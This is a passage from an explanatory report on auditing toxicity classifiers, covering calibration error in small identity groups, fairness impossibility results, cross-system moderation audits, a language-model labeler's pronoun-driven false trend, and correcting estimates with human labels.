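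Surana used the bootstrap to get intervals for the gap between each group's ECE and that of comments without an identity, and none of the eight intervals includes zero. But the bootstrap can't remove the upward bias in ECE, because resampling adds a second round of noise, which raises ECE again. This would explain why the estimates lie near the bottom of their intervals. For the black group, the gap is 0.085 and the interval runs from 0.077 to 0.180. If an ECE came entirely from noise, a second round would raise it by roughly 40%, and the midpoints of the intervals imply rises of 25% to 46% for seven of the eight groups.

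A fairer test would draw many random sets of 83 comments from those without an identity, calculate the average ECE, and compare it with the 0.144 for the Jewish group. Another option is to estimate the noise and subtract it. For squared error, the corrected gap in bin $m$ is

$$(\bar y_m-\bar s_m)^2-\frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m-1}$$

where $\bar y_m$ is the toxic share, $\bar s_m$ the average score and $n_m$ the number of comments. In an experiment on images with 100 bins, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* found that such a correction gave estimates much closer to the true error. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides intervals for a corrected estimate of this kind. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend bins that each hold the same number of examples, because bins of equal width leave some with very few.

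A measure corrected for bias is still imprecise when the sample is small. When Petersen and colleagues applied such a measure to predictions of reoffending among young people in Catalonia, the results for small groups were so uncertain that the team could say almost nothing reliable about fairness.

ECE also ignores the direction of errors, which limits its use for measuring disparities. Surana describes the model as overconfident on comments about identity and gives examples, such as a harmless remark about someone's white skin that scored 0.91. But an ECE of 0.087 could come from scores that are too high, too low, or a mixture. The gap in average scores depends on $b_g$, which the researchers can estimate by subtracting each group's share of toxic comments from its average score. This estimate isn't biased upward in small groups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

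### What happened when Surana tried to repair the model

Surana trained two more models with methods meant to help small groups. Reweighting gives more weight to training comments whose combination of identity and label is rare. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) keeps adjusting the weights during training so that the groups with the largest losses count more.

| Training method | ECE, all comments | ECE, no identity | ECE, white | ECE, Jewish |
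|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.144 |
| Reweighting | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.257 | 0.185 |
| Group DRO | 0.134 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.129 |

Reweighting raised the calibration error for comments about white people from 0.087 to 0.257. Sample size can't explain the increase, because both figures come from the same 276 comments. But the ranking improved, as the probability that a toxic comment mentioning no identity outscored a harmless one about white people rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Reweighting would therefore have looked successful in a study that tested only the ranking. Most of the harmless comments about white people got lower scores, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%.

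Group DRO removed the significant differences in ECE, but only by making calibration about as bad for every group. The equality may also be partly an artifact, because Ricci Lara and colleagues found that the small-sample bias in ECE fades when the true miscalibration is large. If all scores are about 0.12 too high, chance makes the gap larger in some bins and smaller in others, and these changes largely cancel. The extra ECE of small groups then nearly disappears, even if true calibration is no more equal across groups than before.

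Temperature scaling changed nothing, because the best temperature was 1 for all three models. The same temperature applies to all comments, and 91% of the test comments mention no identity, so those comments largely determine which temperature is best. For Group DRO, much of the error also seems to be a shift towards higher scores, which a temperature can't correct. Platt scaling could correct this shift, but Surana didn't test that method.

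Separate thresholds for each group did little better. Surana found that they reduced the excess error rate only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments about white people, and increased it from 9.3 to 11.2 points for comments about Muslims.

Jin and colleagues had more success on Civil Comments with a correction that uses both the score and the identities mentioned. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which splits the comments at most twice, for example by whether they score above 0.6 and then by whether they mention Muslims. The researchers measured calibration with a smooth version of ECE that needs no bins:

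| DistilBERT's scores | Smooth ECE in the worst group |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.119 |
| After correcting each group's average | 0.071 |
| After correcting by score and group | 0.025 |

All three rows use the same test comments, so the drop from 0.119 to 0.025 is good evidence of real miscalibration. It doesn't show how much of the error was specific to the groups, because the experiment didn't include a single ordinary calibration curve for everyone. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary methods such as isotonic regression sometimes calibrated groups better than a separate group-aware step, which needs its own data. A team with few labels should therefore fit one shared curve first and then check the average error in each group.

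### Why group calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Even if the team's scores are calibrated for both women and men, the classifier generally won't make errors equally often in both groups.

This problem became prominent through COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that both could be true. Applied to toxicity, their three conditions are:

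- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Toxic comments have the same average score in each group.
- Harmless comments have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every label perfectly. The reasoning is short. Let toxic comments average $x$ and harmless ones $y$ in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average equals its base rate, so

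$$\pi_g x+(1-\pi_g)y=\pi_g,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y=(1-x)\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

The last fraction differs between groups with different base rates, but $y$, the average score of harmless replies, has to be the same for both. This is possible only if prediction is perfect, with $x$ equal to 1 and $y$ equal to 0. For example, if toxic replies to women and to men both have an average score of 0.6, harmless replies must average 0.055 for women and 0.035 for men. Approximate versions of the conditions also conflict unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

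Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer. The share of flagged comments that really are toxic is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is linked to the error rates by

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their false-positive rates (FPRs) must differ. If a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% on replies to women, 69% of the replies to women that it flags are toxic. For replies to men to have the same PPV and TPR, their FPR must be 3.2%. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made unequal error rates unavoidable.

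A score that is calibrated in each group can have equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups at one threshold. Petersen and colleagues therefore call it a misconception to summarize these results, as people often do, as "a calibrated score can't have equal error rates". Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is about average scores in the toxic and harmless classes, and Chouldechova's is about classifiers with equal PPVs. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when calibration and equal error rates are compatible. In every group, the toxic share must be at least as high as the threshold among flagged comments and below it among the rest. The classifier must also be accurate enough to reach the same error rates in both groups.

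The replies to politicians meet this condition at a threshold of 0.5. Give every flagged reply the toxic share of flagged replies in its group, and do the same for the rest:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged replies | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Score of other replies | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| True-positive rate at 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate at 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Flag rate at 0.5 | 14% | 11% |
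| Average score | 12% | 8% |

The scores are calibrated for both groups, and the error rates are equal. But at a threshold of 0.6, the classifier would flag no replies to men, so it would catch 80% of the abuse against women and none of the abuse against men. An ordinary calibration curve won't by itself equalize error rates at a chosen threshold. The score has to be designed to do that, usually with some loss of accuracy.

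### Choosing what to compare

In the last two rows of that table, the average scores reproduce the true gap of 4 points, while the flag rates give a gap of 3 for the same replies, even though the scores are calibrated and the error rates are equal. Researchers who want to know which group receives more abuse should therefore compare average calibrated probabilities. A threshold is only useful for studying decisions that depend on one.

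| Question | What to compare | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does one group receive or write more toxicity? | Average calibrated scores | The same average error in both groups, ideally zero |
| Does the classifier flag one group more often? | Flag rates at the threshold in use | No labels, but the answer mixes real toxicity with errors |
| Does it flag one group's harmless comments more often? | False-positive rates | Human labels for harmless comments in each group |
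| Does a score of 0.7 mean the same for both groups? | Calibration curves | Human labels across the range of scores in each group |

These measures can disagree even when the analysis is correct. Suppose an auditor finds false-positive rates of 5% for one group of commenters and 3.2% for another. The classifier flags the first group's harmless comments about 1.6 times as often, but the scores may still be calibrated, since the groups' base rates could explain the gap. Statistics can't settle whether that gap is acceptable, a point Chouldechova stresses about fairness in general. A platform that automatically removes flagged comments has more reason to equalize false-positive rates than a research team that only wants to measure abuse.

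Separate calibration curves for each group also suit measurement better than moderation. They can give two comments with the same raw score different probabilities because of who wrote them or whom they mention. This corrects the totals in a study, but on a platform it could mean removing one comment and leaving up a similar one because their authors belong to different groups.

Researchers should choose a measure, like the raters, before they see the results. They should also report both the difference and the ratio, which moved in opposite directions in the comparison of models A and B.

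## What goes wrong when a moderation audit relies on toxicity scores?

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven moderation systems on the same set of more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The hateful sentences had an average score of 0.514 from Perspective and 0.943 from Mistral's moderation endpoint. These averages don't show how often the two systems would make different decisions, and because the audit had no human labels, they don't show which system is more accurate either.

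### Seven systems, identical sentences

The researchers built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", the name of a group, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society" and, almost always, a call to act against the group. Each group has the same 7,668 sentences except for its name, so if a system scores two groups differently, the name must be the reason.

The audit covered Perspective, the OpenAI and Mistral endpoints, and four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). These systems return different kinds of numbers. The two endpoints return a confidence that a text belongs to a category, and Perspective estimates toxicity, not hate speech. The language models rated each sentence from 1 to 10, where 5 meant moderate hate speech and 10 extreme hate speech. The spreads reported for these ratings are multiples of one ninth,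 so the researchers probably subtracted 1 from each rating and divided by 9. A sentence rated as moderate hate speech would then score 0.44, even if the model would label it hateful with complete confidence.

An auditor also can't tell from raw scores which system treats two groups most unequally. For example, the paper gives average scores from six systems for the hateful sentences about "woke people" and about Christians. The last two columns are calculated from those averages.

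| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 | 0.30 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 | 1.81 |

Mistral's endpoint has the smallest gap in points but the second largest in log-odds, because its scores are close to 1, where a small difference in points is a large difference in odds. Neither column shows whether the endpoint treats the two groups alike, which we could learn only from a calibration curve. It does if 0.943 and 0.970 both mean a 99% chance that people would call the sentence hateful, but not if they mean 60% and 80%.

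Calibration can even reverse which group has the higher average. Suppose two sentences about one group both score 0.5, while two about another group score 0.1 and 0.8. The first group has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. But if the calibration curve maps 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 to 2%, 20% and 60%, the first group's average becomes 20% and the second's becomes 31%.

The sentences count as hateful because of how the researchers built them. Many people wouldn't call one possible combination, "All white nationalists are evil, and we need to protest against them immediately," hate speech. The paper also reports higher average scores for sexual orientation (0.822) than for education (0.557) and takes this as a sign of unequal protection. But five of the eight terms for sexual orientation appear to be slurs, and a policy that covers only legally protected groups would produce the same pattern. The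 researchers are now comparing the systems with human perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### What the decision boundaries can rescue

Six of the systems also gave a yes-or-no answer; Perspective doesn't provide one. For each group, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a curve to find the score at which a system becomes more likely than not to flag a sentence. The paper's appendix calls these curves calibration plots, but they relate a system's score to its own flag rather than to a human label, so they can show that a system is consistent but not that its flags are correct.

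The boundaries are still useful, because they connect scores to decisions. Mistral's endpoint flags everything above 0.629, whichever group the sentence mentions, and OpenAI's seems to flag at 0.40. With a fixed threshold $t$ and an average score $m$, the flag rate must lie in this range:

$$\frac{m-t}{1-t}\ \le\ \text{flag rate}\ \le\ \frac{m}{t}$$

The lower limit assumes that flagged sentences score 1 and the rest score just under the threshold $t$. The upper limit, capped at 100%, assumes that flagged sentences score exactly $t$ and the rest score 0.

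Mistral's average score of 0.943 for hateful sentences about "woke people" implies that it flags at least 85% of them. OpenAI's average of 0.417 is compatible with a flag rate anywhere from 3% to 100%, while its flag rate for hateful sentences about Christians must be at least 69%. Because these ranges overlap, even OpenAI's gap of 0.397 points, by far the largest in the table, doesn't prove that its flag rates for the two groups differ, though it makes a difference likely.

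Some disagreements are too large for differences in scale to explain. The researchers also wrote positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people". Mistral's endpoint scored the ones about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them an average of 0.03. Given the two thresholds, Mistral's endpoint flags nearly all of these sentences and OpenAI's flags at most about 8%. Whether praise for the Klan should count as hate speech is a question for whoever writes the policy.

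The language models' flagging boundaries varied by group. Mistral Large started flagging at about 0.4 for Christians but above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs, so an auditor who applied one threshold to its ratings would misreport which sentences the model flagged. For Claude and GPT-4o, the boundary for some slurs was effectively zero, probably just because they flagged nearly every sentence with those slurs, which left too few unflagged ones to locate a boundary.

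The choice of prompt probably explains little of the disagreement between models. Each language model's ratings were very consistent across ten prompts and 1,000 sentences (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9). Mistral Large's results call for more caution because it often refused to rate sentences with slurs, so its averages leave out some of the worst sentences.

### Adding human labels

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services against four datasets that already had labels. These are the results for Civil Comments, on a sample that was half toxic:

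| Service | AUC | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.974 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.817 | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 0.674 | 58.4% | 1.8% |

An auditor with labeled comments can tell a badly chosen threshold from a bad classifier. Perspective missed more than twice as many toxic comments as Amazon's service, but the two ranked comments almost equally well, so a lower threshold for Perspective would close most of the gap. Google's service missed the fewest toxic comments only because it flagged so many comments overall, and its AUC is too low for a different threshold to help much.

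The choice of threshold can make the better service look worse. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly indirect, machine-written hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and Amazon's service missed 52%. Yet Perspective had the higher AUC, 0.829 against 0.792. *Lost in Moderation* therefore recommends that providers give better guidance on setting thresholds.

The Civil Comments results probably overstate performance, because the researchers kept only comments on which all annotators agreed, which removes the hard cases. Amazon may also have trained its service on this data, as Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected in an earlier audit, *Watching the Watchers*.

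Labels also make group comparisons more convincing. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts, whatever its scores mean. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because one group's texts may contain more borderline cases. The labels can also be wrong. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the errors, they judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, to be hateful.

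To avoid both problems, the team changed only the identity words in each sentence. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with a majority-group word. If both versions deserve the same label, the increase is an error that can be detected without human labels. Whether it changes a moderation decision depends on the original score. At a threshold of 0.7, an increase of 0.24 gets a comment flagged if it started at 0.50, but not if it started at 0.10. The test also can't rank the five services by bias, because the same difference in raw scores can mean different things on different services.

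An audit can also have too few harmless examples in its smallest group to compare false-positive rates reliably, even when the whole test set is large. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tested a TikTok video classifier on 790 clips in Vietnamese, English or an undetected language. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips in the undetected group and 4 of 46 in English. With so few clips, this gap of 8 percentage points is not statistically significant.

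### Using a score to hold toxicity constant

A platform may remove more comments from one group than from another because the first group writes more toxic comments. To account for this, an auditor might compare removal rates only among comments with similar toxicity scores. If the rates still differ, the platform seems to be treating the groups unequally.

That conclusion is safe only if the score means the same for both groups. Take an invented platform that treats groups H and G identically. It removes 60% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones, whoever wrote them. In one narrow band of scores, the groups look like this:

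| | Group H | Group G |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic by the reference labels | 60% | 30% |
| Removal rate, toxic comments | 60% | 60% |
| Removal rate, harmless comments | 5% | 5% |
| Removal rate, all comments in the band | 38% | 21.5% |

The auditor sees equal scores and removal rates of 38% and 21.5%, and wrongly concludes that the platform favours G. Write $r_1$ and $r_0$ for the removal rates of toxic and harmless comments, and $f_H(s)$ and $f_G(s)$ for the groups' calibration curves. The false gap at score $s$ is

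$$(r_1-r_0)\,\big[f_H(s)-f_G(s)\big]$$

which here is 0.55 × 0.30, or 16.5 points.

Because of the first factor, a platform looks more biased the better it is at removing toxic comments and leaving harmless ones alone. A platform that made no mistakes would remove 60% of H's comments in this band and 30% of G's.

Different base rates are enough to cause this, even if the classifier isn't prejudiced against anyone. By the odds formula from the section on training labels, a comment with a likelihood ratio of 13.5 has a 60% chance of being toxic in a group with a base rate of 10%, but only a 30% chance in a group with a base rate of 3.1%. So if toxic comments from both groups have the same distribution of scores, and harmless comments do too, the group with the higher base rate will seem to be discriminated against at every score.

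The same error can hide real discrimination. Suppose the platform removes 80% of G's toxic comments and 20% of G's harmless ones, while still removing 60% of H's toxic comments and 5% of H's harmless ones. In the band above, G's removal rate becomes 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%, the same as H's, so the audit finds no difference even though the platform is now much harsher on G.

A separate calibration curve for each group removes the error in this example. The auditor converts each score to a probability with the curve for the author's group, then compares comments with equal probabilities. This comparison still assumes that toxic comments with the same probability are about equally bad in both groups. If group H's toxic comments are mostly threats and group G's are mostly insults, a fair platform might still remove more of H's.

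### The case of YouTube

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, audited YouTube similarly, but with a word list instead of a toxicity score. They examined 84,068 comments under 258 political videos and counted a comment as moderated if it was online in January 2018 but gone by June. About 3.2% had disappeared, and the share was higher under right-leaning videos than under left-leaning ones.

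Comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words and slurs. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated how likely each comment was to appear under a right-leaning video, given its words and several facts about the video, such as its views, its dislikes and how extreme the channel was. They then compared comments with similar likelihoods, and the difference in removals was no longer significant. *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020) describes the same result in terms from fairness research. YouTube failed "independence", which requires equal removal rates overall, but passed "separation", which requires equal rates once the auditor controls for legitimate reasons to remove a comment.

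Passing this test is weaker evidence of neutrality than it sounds. The word list is in effect a toxicity classifier with two scores, 0 and 1. A friendly swear word and a racial slur both score 1, and an insult without a listed word scores 0. If comments with listed words were more hateful under right-leaning videos than under left-leaning ones, a neutral YouTube should have removed those under right-leaning videos more often, so finding no difference would suggest leniency towards the right. The opposite pattern would suggest leniency towards the left, and we can't tell which pattern holds, if either, without human labels.

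The other controls are debatable too. If political opponents report comments under videos they dislike, controlling for dislikes removes part of the unequal treatment the audit was looking for. The researchers also couldn't see whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter had removed a comment. They simulated some of these possibilities. Moderate versions didn't change the result, but extreme ones produced apparent bias in both directions.

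With about 2,700 removals, a real difference may not reach statistical significance. The 2019 paper reports only that it found no evidence of political bias, which is a fair summary. The 2020 paper goes further and calls the likelihood of removal equal. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) still cites it for the claim that moderation decisions are generally unbiased after such controls.

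Replacing the word list with a real toxicity classifier would reduce the error but not remove it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) illustrates this with 448,000 news comments that have both human labels and Perspective classifications. According to the paper, a classifier's mistakes can produce false effects in a regression and hide real ones, whether toxicity is the outcome or an explanatory variable. In one of its examples, Perspective's mistakes make comments with more likes look slightly less toxic.

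### A trend that comes from the word "you"

Researchers also use classifiers to find out where toxicity occurs on a platform, for instance whether discussions become more toxic as replies accumulate. Moderators could use the answer to decide which threads to watch. Yue and Vance measured this trend in 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, once with labels from crowd raters and once with labels from the language model Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave Haiku the same question and definitions as the raters.

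The share of comments labeled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies when raters do the labeling, but rises by 0.93 points when Haiku does. Haiku's increase adds up to 4.7 points by the fifth level, on a site where raters label only 7.6% of comments toxic.

The rise comes mostly from how Haiku treats the word "you". The table shows the share of harmless comments that each labeler flags, by the number of second-person words (such as "you" or "your") in the comment. Detoxify's threshold is set so that it flags as many comments overall as the raters do.

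| Second-person words | Haiku | A single rater | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Four or more | 50.9% | 10.0% | 8.4% |

People say "you" more when they reply to someone. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore makes more false positives deeper in a thread. As with the groups in the previous section, this difference in false positives could make deep replies look more toxic than opening comments even if the two are equally toxic.

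Yue and Vance tested whether the word "you" itself is responsible. In a sample of 60,668 comments, they changed "you" to "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments that addressed someone, and had Haiku label both versions. The gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' fell by 67%, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level, and disappeared among comments in the same thread. The reverse edit, changing "they" to "you" in harmless deep replies, raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

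Swapping pronouns can produce odd sentences, so the researchers also had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, paraphrase comments in natural wording. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the harmless deep replies when the paraphrase kept "you" and 18.1% when it used the third person.

The edit arguably changes what a comment means. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the person in the conversation, but with "they" it insults someone else. Haiku called the first version toxic and the second not toxic, which isn't absurd. None of the raters had called the original toxic, but most comments in the dataset had only four raters. If 20% of readers would call a comment toxic, there is a 41% chance that none of four raters does.

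Still, missed insults can't explain most of the trend. Yue and Vance built a statistical model of the raters to estimate how many borderline comments the majority vote overlooks, and these accounted for at most a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false positives. Ratings from a second group, who saw the comment being answered, also fell slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level. Haiku classifies "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

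The usual fixes didn't work. Showing Haiku the previous comment made the false rise larger, as did telling it that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself. Letting it reason at length before answering made the rise larger still. Asking it for a rating from 0 to 100 and flagging only as many comments as the raters did removed about two-thirds of the distortion.

### High agreement doesn't rule out a false trend

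Before using a language model as a labeler, researchers usually check how well it agrees with a few hundred human labels. That check would have revealed a problem with Haiku, whose Cohen's kappa with the crowd was only about 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single rater. But Yue and Vance prove that a model can show excellent agreement and still produce a false trend.

A labeler that flags 7.6% of comments, as the raters do, and agrees with them at a kappa of 0.9 mislabels only about 1.4% of all comments. If all its false positives are in the deepest replies and all its misses are at the top of threads, its labels will show toxicity rising by 1.65 points per level. If the two kinds of error swap places, its labels will show a fall of 1.30 points. The raters' labels show a fall of 0.12 points, so even a labeler this accurate could be wrong by more than ten times the size of the real effect.

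These are worst cases, and real errors are rarely arranged so badly. On six of the seven sets of comments that Yue and Vance studied, labelers with a higher kappa generally distorted the depth trend less, and no labeler with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed the direction of any trend. But none of the language models came near 0.6. Among the seven models they compared at the raters' flag rate, the two that agreed best with the raters, both Claude models, also distorted the trend most. Giving Haiku eight labeled examples raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the false rise larger, so a team that chose its prompt by kappa would have chosen the one that distorted the trend more.

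Collecting more comments doesn't help either, because a larger sample makes a false trend statistically significant. Haiku's labels and the raters' labels led to different conclusions about the trend in 70% of random samples of 10,000 comments, and in all samples of 50,000 or more. Haiku's labels also distort comparisons between communities. The raters' labels clearly separate 74 pairs of news sites by their share of toxic comments, and Haiku's labels put 16 of those pairs in the opposite order.

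Some disagreements between classifiers arise simply because their thresholds flag different shares of comments. Yue and Vance also measured how the share of toxic comments grows with the length of an article's comment section. Each time the section doubles in size, the share rises by 0.15 points with Detoxify and by 1.58 points with another classifier, IMSYPP. At their usual thresholds, Detoxify flags 3.8% of comments and IMSYPP 37.3%. When the thresholds are adjusted so that both flag as many comments as the raters do, the rises are 0.32 and 0.34 points, and the raters' own figure is 0.32. Adjusting the threshold wasn't enough to correct Haiku's depth trend, because Haiku's errors depend on a comment's place in the conversation.

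With Detoxify, which Yue and Vance use as a stand-in for Perspective, toxicity stays almost flat as threads get deeper, while with Haiku it rises steeply. The two models also give different estimates of how strongly toxicity spreads. By the raters' labels, a reply is 2.39 times as likely to be toxic if the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio is 3.44 with Detoxify at a threshold of 0.6 and 1.80 with Haiku. A team that replaced Perspective with Haiku in January 2027 might therefore report that discussions had started to escalate and that toxicity had become less likely to spread.

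The bias carries over to other forums to varying degrees. Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 points more often than other harmless comments on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia when it was asked each forum's own question, such as whether a comment is hate speech or a personal attack. But on Wikipedia's discussion pages, "you" is about as common early in a conversation as later on, so the bias doesn't create a trend with conversation depth there.

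A team can check for this kind of error by rerunning its analysis on only the comments that raters call harmless. Since none of these comments is toxic by the reference labels, any trend in the flags must come from false positives. In this test, Haiku's flags rise by 1.02 points per level, a single rater's by 0.01 and Detoxify's by 0.07. The team needs labels from every depth, because a few hundred random comments may include hardly any deep replies. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, chooses which comments to label according to how much each one could change the trend.

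## How can an audit correct its estimates with human labels?

An audit can get an unbiased estimate from a biased classifier. The auditor scores every comment, has people label a random sample, and uses the labels to measure the scores' average error in each group. Subtracting that error corrects the group's estimate for all its comments, labeled or not.

### Removing the average error

In the invented study of replies to politicians, 12% of replies to women and 8% of replies to men are toxic. Suppose the classifier gives both groups an average score of 13%, which hides the gap, and people label 1,000 random replies from each group:

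| | Women | Men | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all replies | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0 |
| Average score, labeled replies | 12.8% | 13.3% | −0.5 |
| Toxic share, labeled replies | 11.9% | 8.4% | +3.5 |
| Toxic share minus average score | −0.9 | −4.9 | +4.0 |
| Corrected estimate | 12.1% | 8.1% | +4.0 |

The last row is the sum of the first and fourth rows. This corrected estimate is also better than one based on the labels alone. The labeled replies to women happened to score slightly lower than replies to women in general, so the toxic share among them is probably a little low, and the correction raises it from 11.9% to 12.1%.

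Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, though they note that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator. For $N$ comments in a group, of which people label $n$, it is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}}(y_i-s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the score and $y_i$ is 1 for toxic and 0 for not. If the classifier scores replies to men 5 points too high, a random sample of those replies will also score about 5 points too high, and the second term cancels the error. This works even if the scores are badly miscalibrated. But the labeled comments must be a random sample of the comments under study, and the classifier must not have learned from those labels.

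The variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\text{Var}(y-s)}{n}+\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{N}$$

The second term is usually tiny because it is easy to score more comments. An estimate from the labels alone has variance Var(y)/n, so the scores help if the residual, y − s, varies less than y does. The variance of the estimated gap between two groups is the sum of the variances of their estimates.

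### Why calibration still narrows the interval

Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change the variance of the residuals, but most miscalibration varies with the score. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows that a score can rank items well and still give an unnecessarily wide interval because its values are too far from the true probabilities.

The table shows how large this loss is for the sharper and weaker models from the section on substitutes. Both were calibrated on comments of which 10% were toxic. Normalising their scores to an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, multiplies the odds of each score by 9. The last column shows how many labels, used with the scores, give the same precision as 1,000 labels without them.

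| Scores | Variance of the residual | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 1,000 |
| Weaker model, even split | 0.084 | 930 |
| Weaker model, calibrated | 0.073 | 810 |
| Sharper model, even split | 0.041 | 460 |
| Sharper model, calibrated | 0.034 | 370 |

Normalising raises the weaker model's average score from 10% to 39%, but the estimate corrected with human labels remains unbiased. Calibrating either model reduces the number of labels needed by about a hundred, while switching from the weaker model to the stronger one reduces it by more than four hundred. Discrimination, the ability to separate toxic from non-toxic text, therefore matters more here than calibration.

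Inaccurate predictions can increase the number of labels an audit needs. In the sample that Yue and Vance used for their pronoun edits, Haiku flagged 65.0% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the difference between Haiku's yes-or-no flags and the labels has a variance of 0.178, compared with 0.069 for the labels themselves. An auditor who put the raw flags into the formula would need about 2.6 times as many labels for the same precision as one who used the labels alone.

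Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fix this in *PPI++* by giving the scores a weight λ:

$$\hat\pi_\lambda=\bar y_{\text{labeled}}+\lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}}-\bar s_{\text{labeled}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. When the unlabeled comments far outnumber the labeled ones, the best weight is Cov(y, s)/Var(s), which is also the slope of a straight line fitted to the labels. This is why van der Laan and van der Laan find that PPI++ and straight-line calibration give nearly the same estimate in large samples. For Haiku's flags, the best weight is about 0.19, which reduces the number of labels needed by about 9%.

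An auditor who fits a calibration curve and corrects the estimate with the same labels introduces a small bias, because the curve fits those labels too well. Cross-fitting avoids this. The auditor splits the labels into, say, five parts, fits the curve on four and measures the error on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been held out once. Zrnic and Candès (2023) report in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that when the auditor must also train the classifier on the labels, cross-fitting is consistently more precise than setting some labels aside for training.

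### How many labels does an audit need?

For a 95% interval of plus or minus $h$ around the gap, each group needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,(v_W+v_M)}{h^2}$$

labels, where $v_W$ and $v_M$ are the variances of the residuals for women and men. Without scores, a group with a base rate of 10% has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Estimating the gap to within 2 points therefore takes 3.84 × 0.18/0.0004, or about 1,730 labels per group. Scores that halve the variance of the residuals cut this to about 865.

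| Interval | Labels alone | Weaker model | Variance halved | Sharper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 4 points | 430 | 350 | 215 | 160 |
| ± 2 points | 1,730 | 1,400 | 865 | 650 |
| ± 1 point | 6,910 | 5,590 | 3,460 | 2,590 |

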